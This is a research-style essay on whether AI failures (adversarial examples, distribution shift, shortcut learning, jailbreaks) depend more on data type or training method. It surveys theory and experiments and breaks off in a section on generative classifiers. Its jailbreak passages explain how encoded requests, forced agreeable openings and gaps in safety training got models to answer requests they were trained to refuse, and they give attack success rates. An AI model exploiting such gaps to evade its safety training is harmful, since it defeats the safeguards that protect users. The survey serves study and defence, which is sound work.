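# Do AI safety failures cluster by data type or by training method?

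## Four kinds of failure and what clustering would mean

Machine learning models learn tasks from examples rather than from a programmer's rules, and they fail in ways that ordinary software does not. A classifier misreads a stop sign because someone put a few stickers on it. A diagnostic model does well at the hospitals that supplied its data but poorly at others. A chatbot trained to refuse certain requests answers them when a user rewords them. Researchers have studied these failures for years, but mostly one type of data at a time, with separate literatures for text, images, audio and tables.

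Whether that division makes sense depends on what causes the failures. They might cluster by data type, so that two image models fail alike even if their developers trained them quite differently. They might instead depend mainly on the training method, so that an image model and a text model with the same kind of training share weaknesses. Or both patterns might be side effects of something else, such as the content of the training data. The answer matters to anyone who tests AI systems because it determines whether a specialist in attacks on images can offer much to a team that works on speech.

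### The four failures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In the usual mathematical form, a model f gives the correct answer y for an input x, and the attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than some limit ε, such that f(x + δ) ≠ y. For images, the limit is often 4 or 8 brightness steps per pixel on a scale of 255, too little for a person to notice. Adversarial examples can also be physical objects. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade a face recognition system or impersonate someone else.

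Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use, and it can happen without an attacker. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) defines it as a change in p(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers. Under covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x), the relation between input and answer, stays the same. For example, a lender trains its model on city applicants and then gets applications from farmers, who repay at the same rate as city applicants with the same financial figures. Under concept shift, p(y|x) changes. For example, a recession begins, and applicants with the same figures as those who repaid last year now default. Real shifts nearly always mix these types in unknown proportions.

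One of the 15 tasks in TableShift is to predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. A well-tuned model lost 34.49 percentage points of accuracy on schools absent from its training data. When the task was predicting income in new geographic regions, the loss was only 1.25 points. We can't infer much about the typical shift from either figure, because TableShift includes only tasks on which strong models showed a statistically significant gap.

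A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve that training set: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. Ordinary test images follow the same pattern, so they can't show which rule the network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because the network had learned position. Similarly, a photo classifier can learn to recognise cows by the grass around them and miss a cow on a beach.

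A shortcut is a cause of failure, and distribution shift exposes it. A model can rely on grass to recognize cows without harm if every cow it sees is in a field. One incident can therefore involve both. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the X-ray, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. The token was the shortcut, and the shift came when the detector was used at new hospitals. A tally that listed shortcut failures and shift failures separately would count the detector twice.

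A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it learned to refuse in safety training, the stages in which developers teach a model to turn down harmful requests and behave as intended. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) shows Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model of that year, refusing to help with vandalism and then answering the same request when it was written in an unusual text encoding. The attack worked because the model read the encoded request correctly. Wei and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the response is on topic, and they label the outcome "unclear" if the model misunderstood the request. Jailbreaks differ in this way from adversarial examples, which are meant to make a model misread its input.

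Wei and colleagues propose two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write an input on which refusing would conflict with the other two objectives. The second is mismatched generalization. Safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a vast general corpus, so a model may be able to interpret a kind of input on which it was never trained to refuse. This is also a distribution shift, but only relative to the safety training. Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96 percent of the prompts that Wei and colleagues evaluated, though developers have long since replaced the models tested. The explanation remains partly conjecture. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of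 Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for particular failures as poorly understood.

### Data type, training method and the other suspects

Modality is the type of data a model takes in, here text, images, audio or tables. Vassilev and colleagues write that their taxonomy of attacks on predictive models is independent of modality. This shows that the same categories of attack make sense for every modality, but not how often the attacks succeed. Tables also differ from images and audio, which are raw signals. As Gardner and colleagues point out, the columns of a table usually hold features that somebody extracted beforehand, such as counts or coded survey answers. An image network does some of this extraction itself.

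A training paradigm is the way developers train a model: its objective, its stages and its supervision. In supervised learning, the model fits examples that come with correct answers. In self-supervised pretraining, it fills in missing parts of unlabelled data. In reinforcement learning, it adjusts its behaviour to earn reward. A modern chatbot goes through several such stages, with safety training among the later ones. The paradigm does not include the data, the model's size or its architecture, which is the internal layout of the network. The stars and moons example shows why architecture should be treated separately. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image, could not have learned the position rule, even from the same pictures and labels.

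Other factors, such as input encoding and model size, could produce a pattern that looks like clustering by data type or training method. Data may enter a model as continuous pixel values or as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and large and small models are mostly found in different fields.

A third factor is the content of the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. This shortcut came from what the data contained, not from its being images. A table with a column for "doctor marked this lesion" would offer the same shortcut, and an image collection without ink would not.

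Failure rates may also depend on how much freedom the attacker has. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why the rules differ so much between images and chatbots. If an attacker turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, "dog" is the correct answer, so researchers limit how far the image may change. A chatbot should never produce harmful output whatever the input, so there is no natural limit on what the attacker may write. Some studies also let the attacker retrain the model. If language models fail more often than image models in tests, these looser rules could be the whole reason.

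The limits on image attackers are also a convention of research. Vassilev and colleagues cite a commercial detector of phishing web pages that flagged 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred the images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the academic literature.

### Why a comparison of fields compares everything at once

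Text models today are mostly large transformers (the architecture behind nearly all chatbots) with extensive pretraining and safety training. For tables, Gardner and colleagues reported in 2023 that gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small flowcharts, were still the state of the art on many tasks. The two fields therefore differ in architecture, size, training stages, encoding and data source as well as modality, and comparing their failure rates can't show which of these made the difference. The problem is most extreme for jailbreaks, because a decision tree that scores loan applications has no refusals to bypass. A count of jailbreaks by modality therefore largely reflects where developers have applied safety training.

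This confound has misled researchers even within one modality. Two groups had reported that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks at recognising images. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) noticed that the usual comparison was between a transformer with about 86 million parameters and a convolutional network with about 25 million, and that the two also differed in training data, training length and augmentation (random alterations of the training images). They instead used a transformer with about 22 million parameters and trained both networks for 100 passes over the same images. The two then had almost identical ordinary accuracy, 76.8 and 76.9 percent.

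What followed was messier than either side might have hoped:

- After adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels, the transformer kept 40.32 percent accuracy under a standard attack and the convolutional network 32.26. Bai and colleagues then replaced the convolutional network's activation function, the simple formula that each unit applies to its input, with the smoother one that transformers use. Its accuracy rose to 40.27 percent and the gap was gone.
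- Against textured patches pasted onto the image, the convolutional network managed 19.7 percent and the transformer 47.7. With two of the transformer's augmentation methods, the convolutional network reached 52.4.
- On unusual photographs and corrupted images the transformer stayed ahead, by 9.0 points on one benchmark. Changes to the training recipe made little difference there, and Bai and colleagues credit the architecture.

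So a single claim about robustness had at least two explanations, depending on the failure. Bai and colleagues count the activation function as part of the training recipe, though it is part of the network, so even this careful study does not fully separate training from everything else. Matching the recipes also has a drawback. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) objects that the shorter, plainer recipe made the transformer perform well below its usual standard, and instead compares each architecture under its own best recipe. That design is better for choosing a model to deploy, but it again confounds architecture with training, which makes it harder to identify causes.

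### Three tests of clustering

**Prediction.** One test of clustering is whether modality or training method better predicts how often a model fails. This requires failure rates that measure the same thing in every group, and they often do not. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on the same model, which reported success rates of 89 and 31 percent. The method with the higher rate had 392 tries at each request and needed only one to work, while the other had a single try. If a request has a 1 percent chance of success per try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 percent.

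The programs that judge whether an attack succeeded also introduce errors. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both truly fail half the time. A judge that is right on 80 percent of each system's outputs can still report failure rates of 60 percent for one and 46 percent for the other, if it overcounts failures for the first and undercounts them for the second. They conclude that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and measure them accurately. This is even harder to achieve across modalities. "Attack success rate" can mean the share of images that a classifier gets wrong after a tiny change to the pixels or the share of harmful requests that a chatbot answers after unlimited rewording, and the difference between those two rates is meaningless. Benchmarks of distribution shift have a milder version of the problem,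 which is why some report effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what accuracy on unshifted data predicts.

Chance can also affect how a model fails. D'Amour and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the same data with the same method, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting values. The models did equally well on ordinary test data but differed on tests designed to find weaknesses. This happened with photographs, medical images, text and health records. One model per group is therefore too few, because a difference between two models may come from the seed alone.

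**Transfer.** If failures cluster by modality, attacks and defences should carry over from one image model to another but not to text models. If failures cluster by training method, attacks and defences should carry over between image and text models trained the same way. Transfer within a modality is already well known. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who train a substitute model, craft adversarial examples on it and use them against a target whose internals they cannot see. A likely reason is that models of the same task learn overlapping boundaries between categories.

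Transfer in this literal sense is usually impossible between modalities, since nobody can add a change in brightness to a sentence. The method can transfer, as can a defence such as adversarial training, but methods do not always work on a new kind of data. When researchers tried attacks designed for continuous data on network traffic, whose fields have to obey fixed rules, the attacks produced impossible examples. It is hard to attribute that failure to modality alone, because the encoding also changed.

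One test is to make **the same single change** to training in every group and see whether the failure rate moves by the same amount in each. Because the experimenter chooses what varies, this avoids much of the confound. This test's results are also the easiest to misread, as a small invented example shows.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose researchers train image models and text models with two methods, A and B, and measure comparable failure rates in percent. Here are three possible results.

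| Invented result | Images, A | Images, B | Text, A | Text, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training dominates | 60 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Data type dominates | 60 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Crossover | 60 | 30 | 20 | 50 |

In the top row, switching from A to B removes 30 points for both images and text, while switching from images to text removes only 10 under either method. Statisticians split such a table into an overall mean, an effect for each factor and an interaction, which *Testable Hypotheses for Unbalanced Neuroimaging Data* defines as the difference between a cell's actual value and the value it would have if the effects added up. The mean here is 40. Method A adds 15 and B subtracts 15; images add 5 and text subtracts 5. Adding these effects to the mean gives all four cells exactly, so the interaction is zero. Training method accounts for 90 percent of the variation, measured by squared deviations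 from the mean, and data type accounts for 10 percent.

The middle row reverses those shares but agrees with the top row in two cells, images under A (60) and text under B (20). If image researchers used only method A and text researchers used only method B, they would observe a gap of 40 points but could not tell whether training or data type caused most of it. Anyone who compares published results from two fields has the same problem. Collecting more results of the same kind does not help, because someone has to test the missing combinations, images under B and text under A.

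In the crossover row, switching to method B halves failures on images and more than doubles them on text. The averages hide this. Both methods average 40 percent, which makes training seem irrelevant, while images average 45 percent and text 35, which makes data type seem to matter a little. The interaction between data type and training method accounts for 90 percent of the variation, so neither factor alone explains the failures. A team that tried method B on images and then adopted it for text because it worked would have made failures on text much more frequent.

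The result in the top row also depends on the scale used. The two drops are equal in points, but B cuts image failures by half and text failures by 60 percent, so in proportional terms the effect of training seems to depend on the data type. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, when both factors affect the outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of these two scales. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) reports that genetic effects on height differ between men and women in centimetres but not on a logarithmic scale. It also shows that a reversal of direction survives any rescaling that keeps values in the same order. A crossover is therefore much firmer evidence of an interaction than two drops of unequal size.

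Crossovers do occur in AI systems. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested attacks that push multimodal models towards a chosen wrong answer through the typed prompt, speech or words visible in the picture. On one benchmark, the typed prompt was the strongest channel against Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, with a success rate of 76.90 percent, and against Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with 46.56 percent. Visible words were the strongest against Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 56.72 percent, and against a smaller Gemini model. The strongest channel changes from model to model, which counts against any claim that one modality is always the weak one. This doesn't show that training is the cause, because these models differ in more than their training.

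## What theory predicts about data type and training

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these failures, and each implies something about whether data type or training should matter. Most address one kind of failure, usually in images, so some of the predictions below apply an explanation to cases it wasn't developed for.

### Small changes that add up

Early explanations of adversarial examples blamed overfitting and the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. A simpler one is that many tiny changes add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker may change every input by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to raise each input that has a positive weight by ε and lower each input that has a negative weight by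 ε. All the changes then push the output the same way, and it moves by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n,

where n is the number of inputs and m is the mean absolute weight. The change to any single input stays tiny however large n is, but the total keeps growing.

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, three for each pixel. Suppose a linear model has a mean absolute weight of 0.01, and each input shifts by ε = 8/255, or eight brightness steps, in the direction that raises the output. The output then rises by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. For a table with 20 columns on the same scale and the same mean weight, it rises by about 0.006. Random noise of the same size would have little effect even on the photograph's output, because most of the changes would cancel. The typical movement would be about 0.017 if all the weights were equally large.

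Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since developers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. A one-step attack based on this idea made one network misclassify 89.4 percent of altered handwritten digits. After adversarial training, a network of the same kind misclassified 17.9 percent. So even the original version of the argument allowed training to make a large difference.

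The 154-fold gap between the photograph and the table assumes that both models have the same weights, which is unrealistic. Developers usually start a network with smaller weights when each unit has more inputs, so that signals keep a steady size from layer to layer. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that the typical weight then shrinks as 1/√n, so vulnerability grows as √n instead of n. This makes the photograph model about 12 times as vulnerable as the table model. If the photograph model's weights average 0.01, the table model's average about 0.12, and their outputs move by 0.96 and 0.08 respectively. Even these figures mean little without the distance to the decision boundary, because multiplying every weight by ten moves the output ten times as far without changing any decision.

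The proof of the √n rule covers common networks at the start of training, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the rule on trained ones. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, and enlarged the images to as much as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, which adds inputs but no information. Ordinary accuracy stayed the same, while vulnerability rose with √n. With stronger adversarial training, the rise shrank and then disappeared, though accuracy began to fall at about that point. The number of inputs therefore mattered a lot under ordinary training but hardly at all under strong adversarial training, the same kind of interaction as in the two-by-two example.

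*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear account. It reports that a network's output bends more often along the direction of an attack than along a random direction, and concludes that this falsifies the account's basic assumption. However, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the local slope alone predicted vulnerability almost perfectly across several training methods. Both results can be true if the bends are frequent but mostly slight. The linear argument would then be a decent approximation, even though it describes poorly what networks compute. It does not apply directly to text, because words are discrete and can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

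### High-dimensional geometry

Another group of explanations attributes failures to the high-dimensional space that contains the data. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but an attack that searched along the spheres still found some. On the inner sphere, the nearest mistake was on average 0.18 away from a random point, while the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

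Gilmer and colleagues proved that something like this must happen to any model with a fixed error rate. If the model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function (2.33 for p = 0.99). At 99 percent accuracy, that is roughly 0.5 in 20 dimensions and 0.04 in 3,072. The bound shrinks because nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. Even if all the mistakes were in a single cap around a pole, covering 1 percent of the surface, the cap would reach almost to the equator and so be close to nearly every point on the sphere.

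In this account, training matters only through its effect on the error rate, but that effect can determine whether a network has adversarial examples at all. A network whose form suited the task learned a perfect boundary from unlimited data and had no adversarial examples. When trained on only a million points, the same network still made no mistakes on 20 million random tests but had adversarial examples.

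Spheres are a convenient toy. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, moved the argument to a cube in which each of n inputs lies between 0 and 1, as pixel values do, and dropped the need for any errors at all. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube. For a random member of that class, the probability that the classifier either gets it wrong already or can be made to by a change of length ε is at least

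1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere, equal to 1 if the class fills the cube evenly. (This version comes from Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, who corrected a misprint in the original.) With U = 1 and ε = 1 the probability is over 99 percent. A change of length 1, shared equally, alters each of 3,072 pixel values by 0.018, which is fewer than five brightness steps. Shared among 20 table columns, it alters each by 0.22, more than a fifth of the column's range. So if the assumptions held, images would be in much more trouble than small tables.

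The assumptions behind the guarantee that adversarial examples exist probably don't hold for real images. Pictures of cats do not fill the cube of possible images evenly, because neighbouring pixels tend to look alike. If the maximum density of the data, U, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, n, the guarantee no longer applies. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class sits in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added. It also proves that one does exist if all the classes sit in small, well-separated regions, though training may not find it.

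Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured real image classes and found that their volumes do shrink at least exponentially as resolution rises. But when they put their estimates into the formula above, the guaranteed probability came out below zero, which guarantees nothing. Adversarial examples still became easier to make at higher resolutions. They compared resolutions from 64×64 to 400×400 across three datasets and 192 networks. For the most robust network at each resolution, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90 percent of images fell about 6-fold for photographs of food and more than 20-fold for AI-generated pictures. The √n rule would predict a 39-fold fall. The theorems therefore describe a real pattern in these data but don't explain it, and the researchers leave open whether the geometry, the data or the networks are responsible.

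The most telling evidence on clustering comes from Shafahi and colleagues, who enlarged handwritten digits to 56×56 pixels (3,136 inputs) and compared them with CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 inputs). Both tasks have ten classes. Classifiers were far more vulnerable on the photographs, with or without adversarial training. Both datasets consist of images with nearly the same number of inputs, so neither modality nor input count can explain the difference. They attribute it to complexity, since digits vary in a few simple ways and photographs in many. If they are right, "image model" is too broad a category to predict much about vulnerability.

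Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, consider a different geometric feature, the possibility that real data occupy something like a thin sheet inside a much larger space. A classifier can learn the right boundary on the sheet and still be wrong just off it, and the more directions that lead off the sheet, the more room an attacker has. A table with nearly independent columns has few such directions, so it should give an attacker less room than a picture does. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the concentration theorems as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples on its own.

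### Useful patterns that break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) suggests that in adversarial examples the model is responding to real patterns that people can't see, whereas the explanations so far treat these examples as malfunctions. The paper codes correct answers as y = +1 or −1 and calls a feature f useful if it correlates with the answer, meaning that the average of y·f(x) over inputs x is above zero. A feature is robustly useful if this average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. Some features are useful but not robustly useful, and ordinary training doesn't steer a model away from them because it rewards only accuracy.

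To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues relabelled a training set:

1. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and choose another class, say cat.
2. Alter the photograph slightly so that an ordinary model classifies it as a cat.
3. Put the altered photograph in a new training set with the label "cat".

To a person, the resulting training set looks entirely mislabelled. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new model on it, and that model classified unaltered, correctly labelled photographs with good accuracy. If the alterations had been meaningless noise that happened to fool one particular model, the new model could not have learned anything about real cats from them.

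In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took the opposite approach and built a training set that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained model. Ordinary training on this set produced a model that held up well under attack. When they repeated the procedure with the features of an ordinary model, the result was accurate but had almost no robustness. The second round of training was ordinary in both cases, and only the data differed. On this account, a model is vulnerable only when its data contain fragile predictors and its training method lets the model rely on them, so an engineer could prevent the vulnerability by changing either the data or the method.

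This explanation has known gaps. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit features of this kind, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability can have other sources. Gabriel Goh pointed out that the formal definition also admits contrived features, made by mixing a robust useful feature with a fragile useless one. Ilyas and colleagues reply that a model trained on such mixtures would have failed on ordinary photographs, so the experiment shows more than the definition captures. The inference seems right to me, but it means the definition explains less than it appears to.

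A newer explanation attributes the fragility to how networks represent features. Networks often represent more features than they have internal dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions for different features must then overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Suppose 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 moves the target by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. This is the linear argument applied to internal features instead of pixels. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the interference normally stays small.

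*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this in small networks with a controlled number of internal dimensions. With one dimension per class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely followed the directions the theory predicts are optimal. Although the training method stayed the same, transfer between networks depended on the data. When the inputs were uncorrelated, each network arranged its features differently and only 5 percent of attacks transferred, compared with 98 percent when strong correlations forced the networks into the same arrangement up to a rotation.

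Training also plays a role. Stevinson and colleagues raised the weight decay, a common setting that keeps weights small, in image classifiers without a built-in bottleneck. The correlation between actual attacks and the pattern predicted from overlap rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The correlation measures how well the theory describes the attacks, not how often they succeed. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it.

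In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy models, they found that more superposition made networks more vulnerable and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition. They measured superposition indirectly, by how accurately another network could reconstruct ResNet18's internal activity from a few features at a time.

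The two accounts disagree about where the fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues treat a fragile feature as a pattern in the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps. Gorton and Lewis reinterpret the relabelling experiment in this way, suggesting that the alterations carry interfering mixtures of features that are useful in their own right. Varying the overlap while holding the data fixed would help decide between the two accounts, but nobody yet has a direct way to do that in a large model.

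### Why training favours the easy cue

Shortcuts need a different explanation, because they cause failures without an attacker. The usual one starts from cross-entropy, the standard training objective for classifiers. If a model assigns probability p to the correct answer, its loss is −log p, and training pushes up that answer's score in proportion to 1 − p. The push is therefore fifty times weaker at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5.

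Now suppose that grass identifies the cow in 95 of 100 photographs. The network learns grass first because it is easy, and p soon approaches 1 on those 95. They also show the cow's shape, but they now contribute almost nothing to learning it. Only the other five still contribute much, and a large network can memorise those instead of learning the shape.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and demonstrated it with pictures of cats and dogs. When the dog pictures were made brighter and the cat pictures darker, the network classified by brightness alone. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows that a small change to the training data can cause the effect. In a task with two features, shifting the training points slightly let one feature alone separate the classes. The network then ignored the other feature, which it had used before the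 shift.

In both demonstrations the easy cue worked perfectly on the training data, so nothing in the data favoured a different feature. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes a linear task in which the proper feature is always right and the shortcut is only usually right, yet the trained model still relies more on the shortcut. The paper traces this to a bias towards the widest possible margin between the classes. The model handles most examples with the shortcut and fits the exceptions by using noise, which doesn't help on new exceptions.

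Because this reasoning applies equally to images and text, it predicts that models trained on the same objective should be equally likely to rely on a cue of given strength and ease of learning in any modality. The data determine which cues are available. The argument plausibly covers tabular data too, because gradient-boosted trees fit each new tree to the remaining errors. Changing the objective should change the outcome, and generative classifiers, which have to model the whole input, are one way to test this.

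### Why safety training leaves gaps

Wei and colleagues also attribute jailbreaks mainly to training. Their example of competing objectives is an attack that tells the model to begin its reply agreeably. They hypothesise that the attack works for two reasons. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions. Once the reply has begun agreeably, a refusal is also an unlikely continuation of the text. Both pressures come from what developers trained the model to do, and neither depends on the request being text.

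Mismatched generalization does give data type an indirect role. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes the mismatch to safety training using relatively little data, which lets a model overfit to the attack patterns it has seen. It predicts that techniques a model resists one at a time may succeed in combination. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies both of Wei and colleagues' causes to models that take images as well as text. If a developer teaches a model to read pictures but runs safety training mostly on text, harmful requests should succeed more often in pictures than in text. In a benchmark this would look like clustering by modality, but more safety training on pictures should make it disappear. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* applies similar reasoning within text by examining which domains of language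 each stage of training covered.

This explanation can be too flexible, because after any successful jailbreak one can say that safety training must not have covered that input. To test it, researchers have to measure or control the coverage first. Wider coverage should fix a mismatch, but an attack that exploits competing objectives may keep working on inputs that safety training covered well.

### Predictions to test

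In these theories, data type affects safety failures only through things that tend to vary with it, such as the number of inputs, the complexity of the data or the coverage of safety training. Several of the predictions can hold at once because they concern different failures.

| Account | Role of the data | Role of training | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes add up | More inputs make a model more vulnerable, roughly as √n | Strong adversarial training removes the effect | Under ordinary training, resolution makes no difference |
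| High-dimensional geometry | Complex classes are more vulnerable than simple ones with equally many inputs | Training can approach a limit set by the data but not pass it | Simple and complex data prove equally vulnerable after the best available training |
| Fragile useful features | Models of similar data share weaknesses | Adversarial training discourages fragile features | Removing these features from the data does not help |
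| Overlapping internal features | Correlations in the data decide which attacks transfer | Compression increases overlap; adversarial training reduces it | Changing the overlap on fixed data leaves vulnerability the same |
| Gradient starvation | Data supply the cue, in any modality | A different objective reduces reliance on the cue | Equally strong and easy cues have different effects in different modalities under one objective |
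| Gaps in safety training | A new modality is weak while safety training neglects it | Wider coverage closes the gap, but conflicts between objectives remain | A modality stays weaker after equal coverage |

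## Experiments that change how classifiers are trained

If gradient starvation causes shortcuts, a different training objective should change how much a model relies on them. Researchers can test this by training models on the same data with different objectives. But two models can fail differently even when their training is nearly identical, so it helps to know how large those differences are before attributing a change in failures to the objective.

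### Same training, different failures

D'Amour and colleagues measured such differences in 2020. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Arbitrary details of training then determine which of these models the developer gets.

The early weeks of an epidemic are a simple example. In a standard model, infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the number of people an infected person infects per day and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Growth of 0.2 per day could come from β = 0.3 and D = 10, or from β = 0.4 and D = 5. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but 30 percent of the population has the disease at the peak with the first pair and only 15 percent with the second.

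To look for the same problem in real systems, D'Amour and colleagues stress-tested retrained copies of several models. In one test, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet, a set of more than a million labelled pictures, varying only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary pictures averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated pictures, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, two copies chosen at random would differ by more than 6.6 points one time in 20.

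A larger network, pretrained on about 300 million images, did not solve the problem. Its standard deviation was only 0.8 points on pixelated pictures but 1.9 on low-contrast pictures.

For text, they pretrained five copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, and fine-tuned each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models agreed closely with human ratings (correlations between 0.87 and 0.90). The stress test checked, for a range of occupations, whether a model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". The correlation between a model's gender associations and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar gender associations, so part of the variation arose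 before fine-tuning.

The health records are the closest of these cases to tables, since they consist of lab results, medications and diagnosis codes. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury in hospital patients, using five random seeds for each of three types of network unit. On unaltered records, the models scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure of how well they ranked patients by risk. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores dropped and varied more. Two models that differed only in their seed each changed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times.

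The genomics experiment used 1,000 linear models, not neural networks, to predict eye pressure from genetic variants. People often inherit neighbouring variants together, so one can stand in for another, and the models differed in which variant represented each cluster. The rank correlation between the models' performance on British participants and on non-British participants was only 0.135, so choosing the best model on British data was little help in finding a good one for non-British participants.

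These models are old, and we shouldn't expect the same spreads in current systems. The experiments also measured different things, so they can't show whether underspecification affects photographs more than text. But D'Amour and colleagues found it in every type of data they tried, so it is unlikely to cluster by data type. Underspecification also limits how much training method can explain, because if the data and the objective had forced a model to use a shortcut, every copy would have relied on it to the same degree.

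### Training a model on the whole input

A change of objective can make a much larger difference. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared two kinds of classifier. The standard kind is discriminative and learns p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of the input given the label, and applies Bayes' rule at test time:

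p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x).

Since p(x) is the same for every label, the classifier picks the label with the largest p(x|y) p(y).

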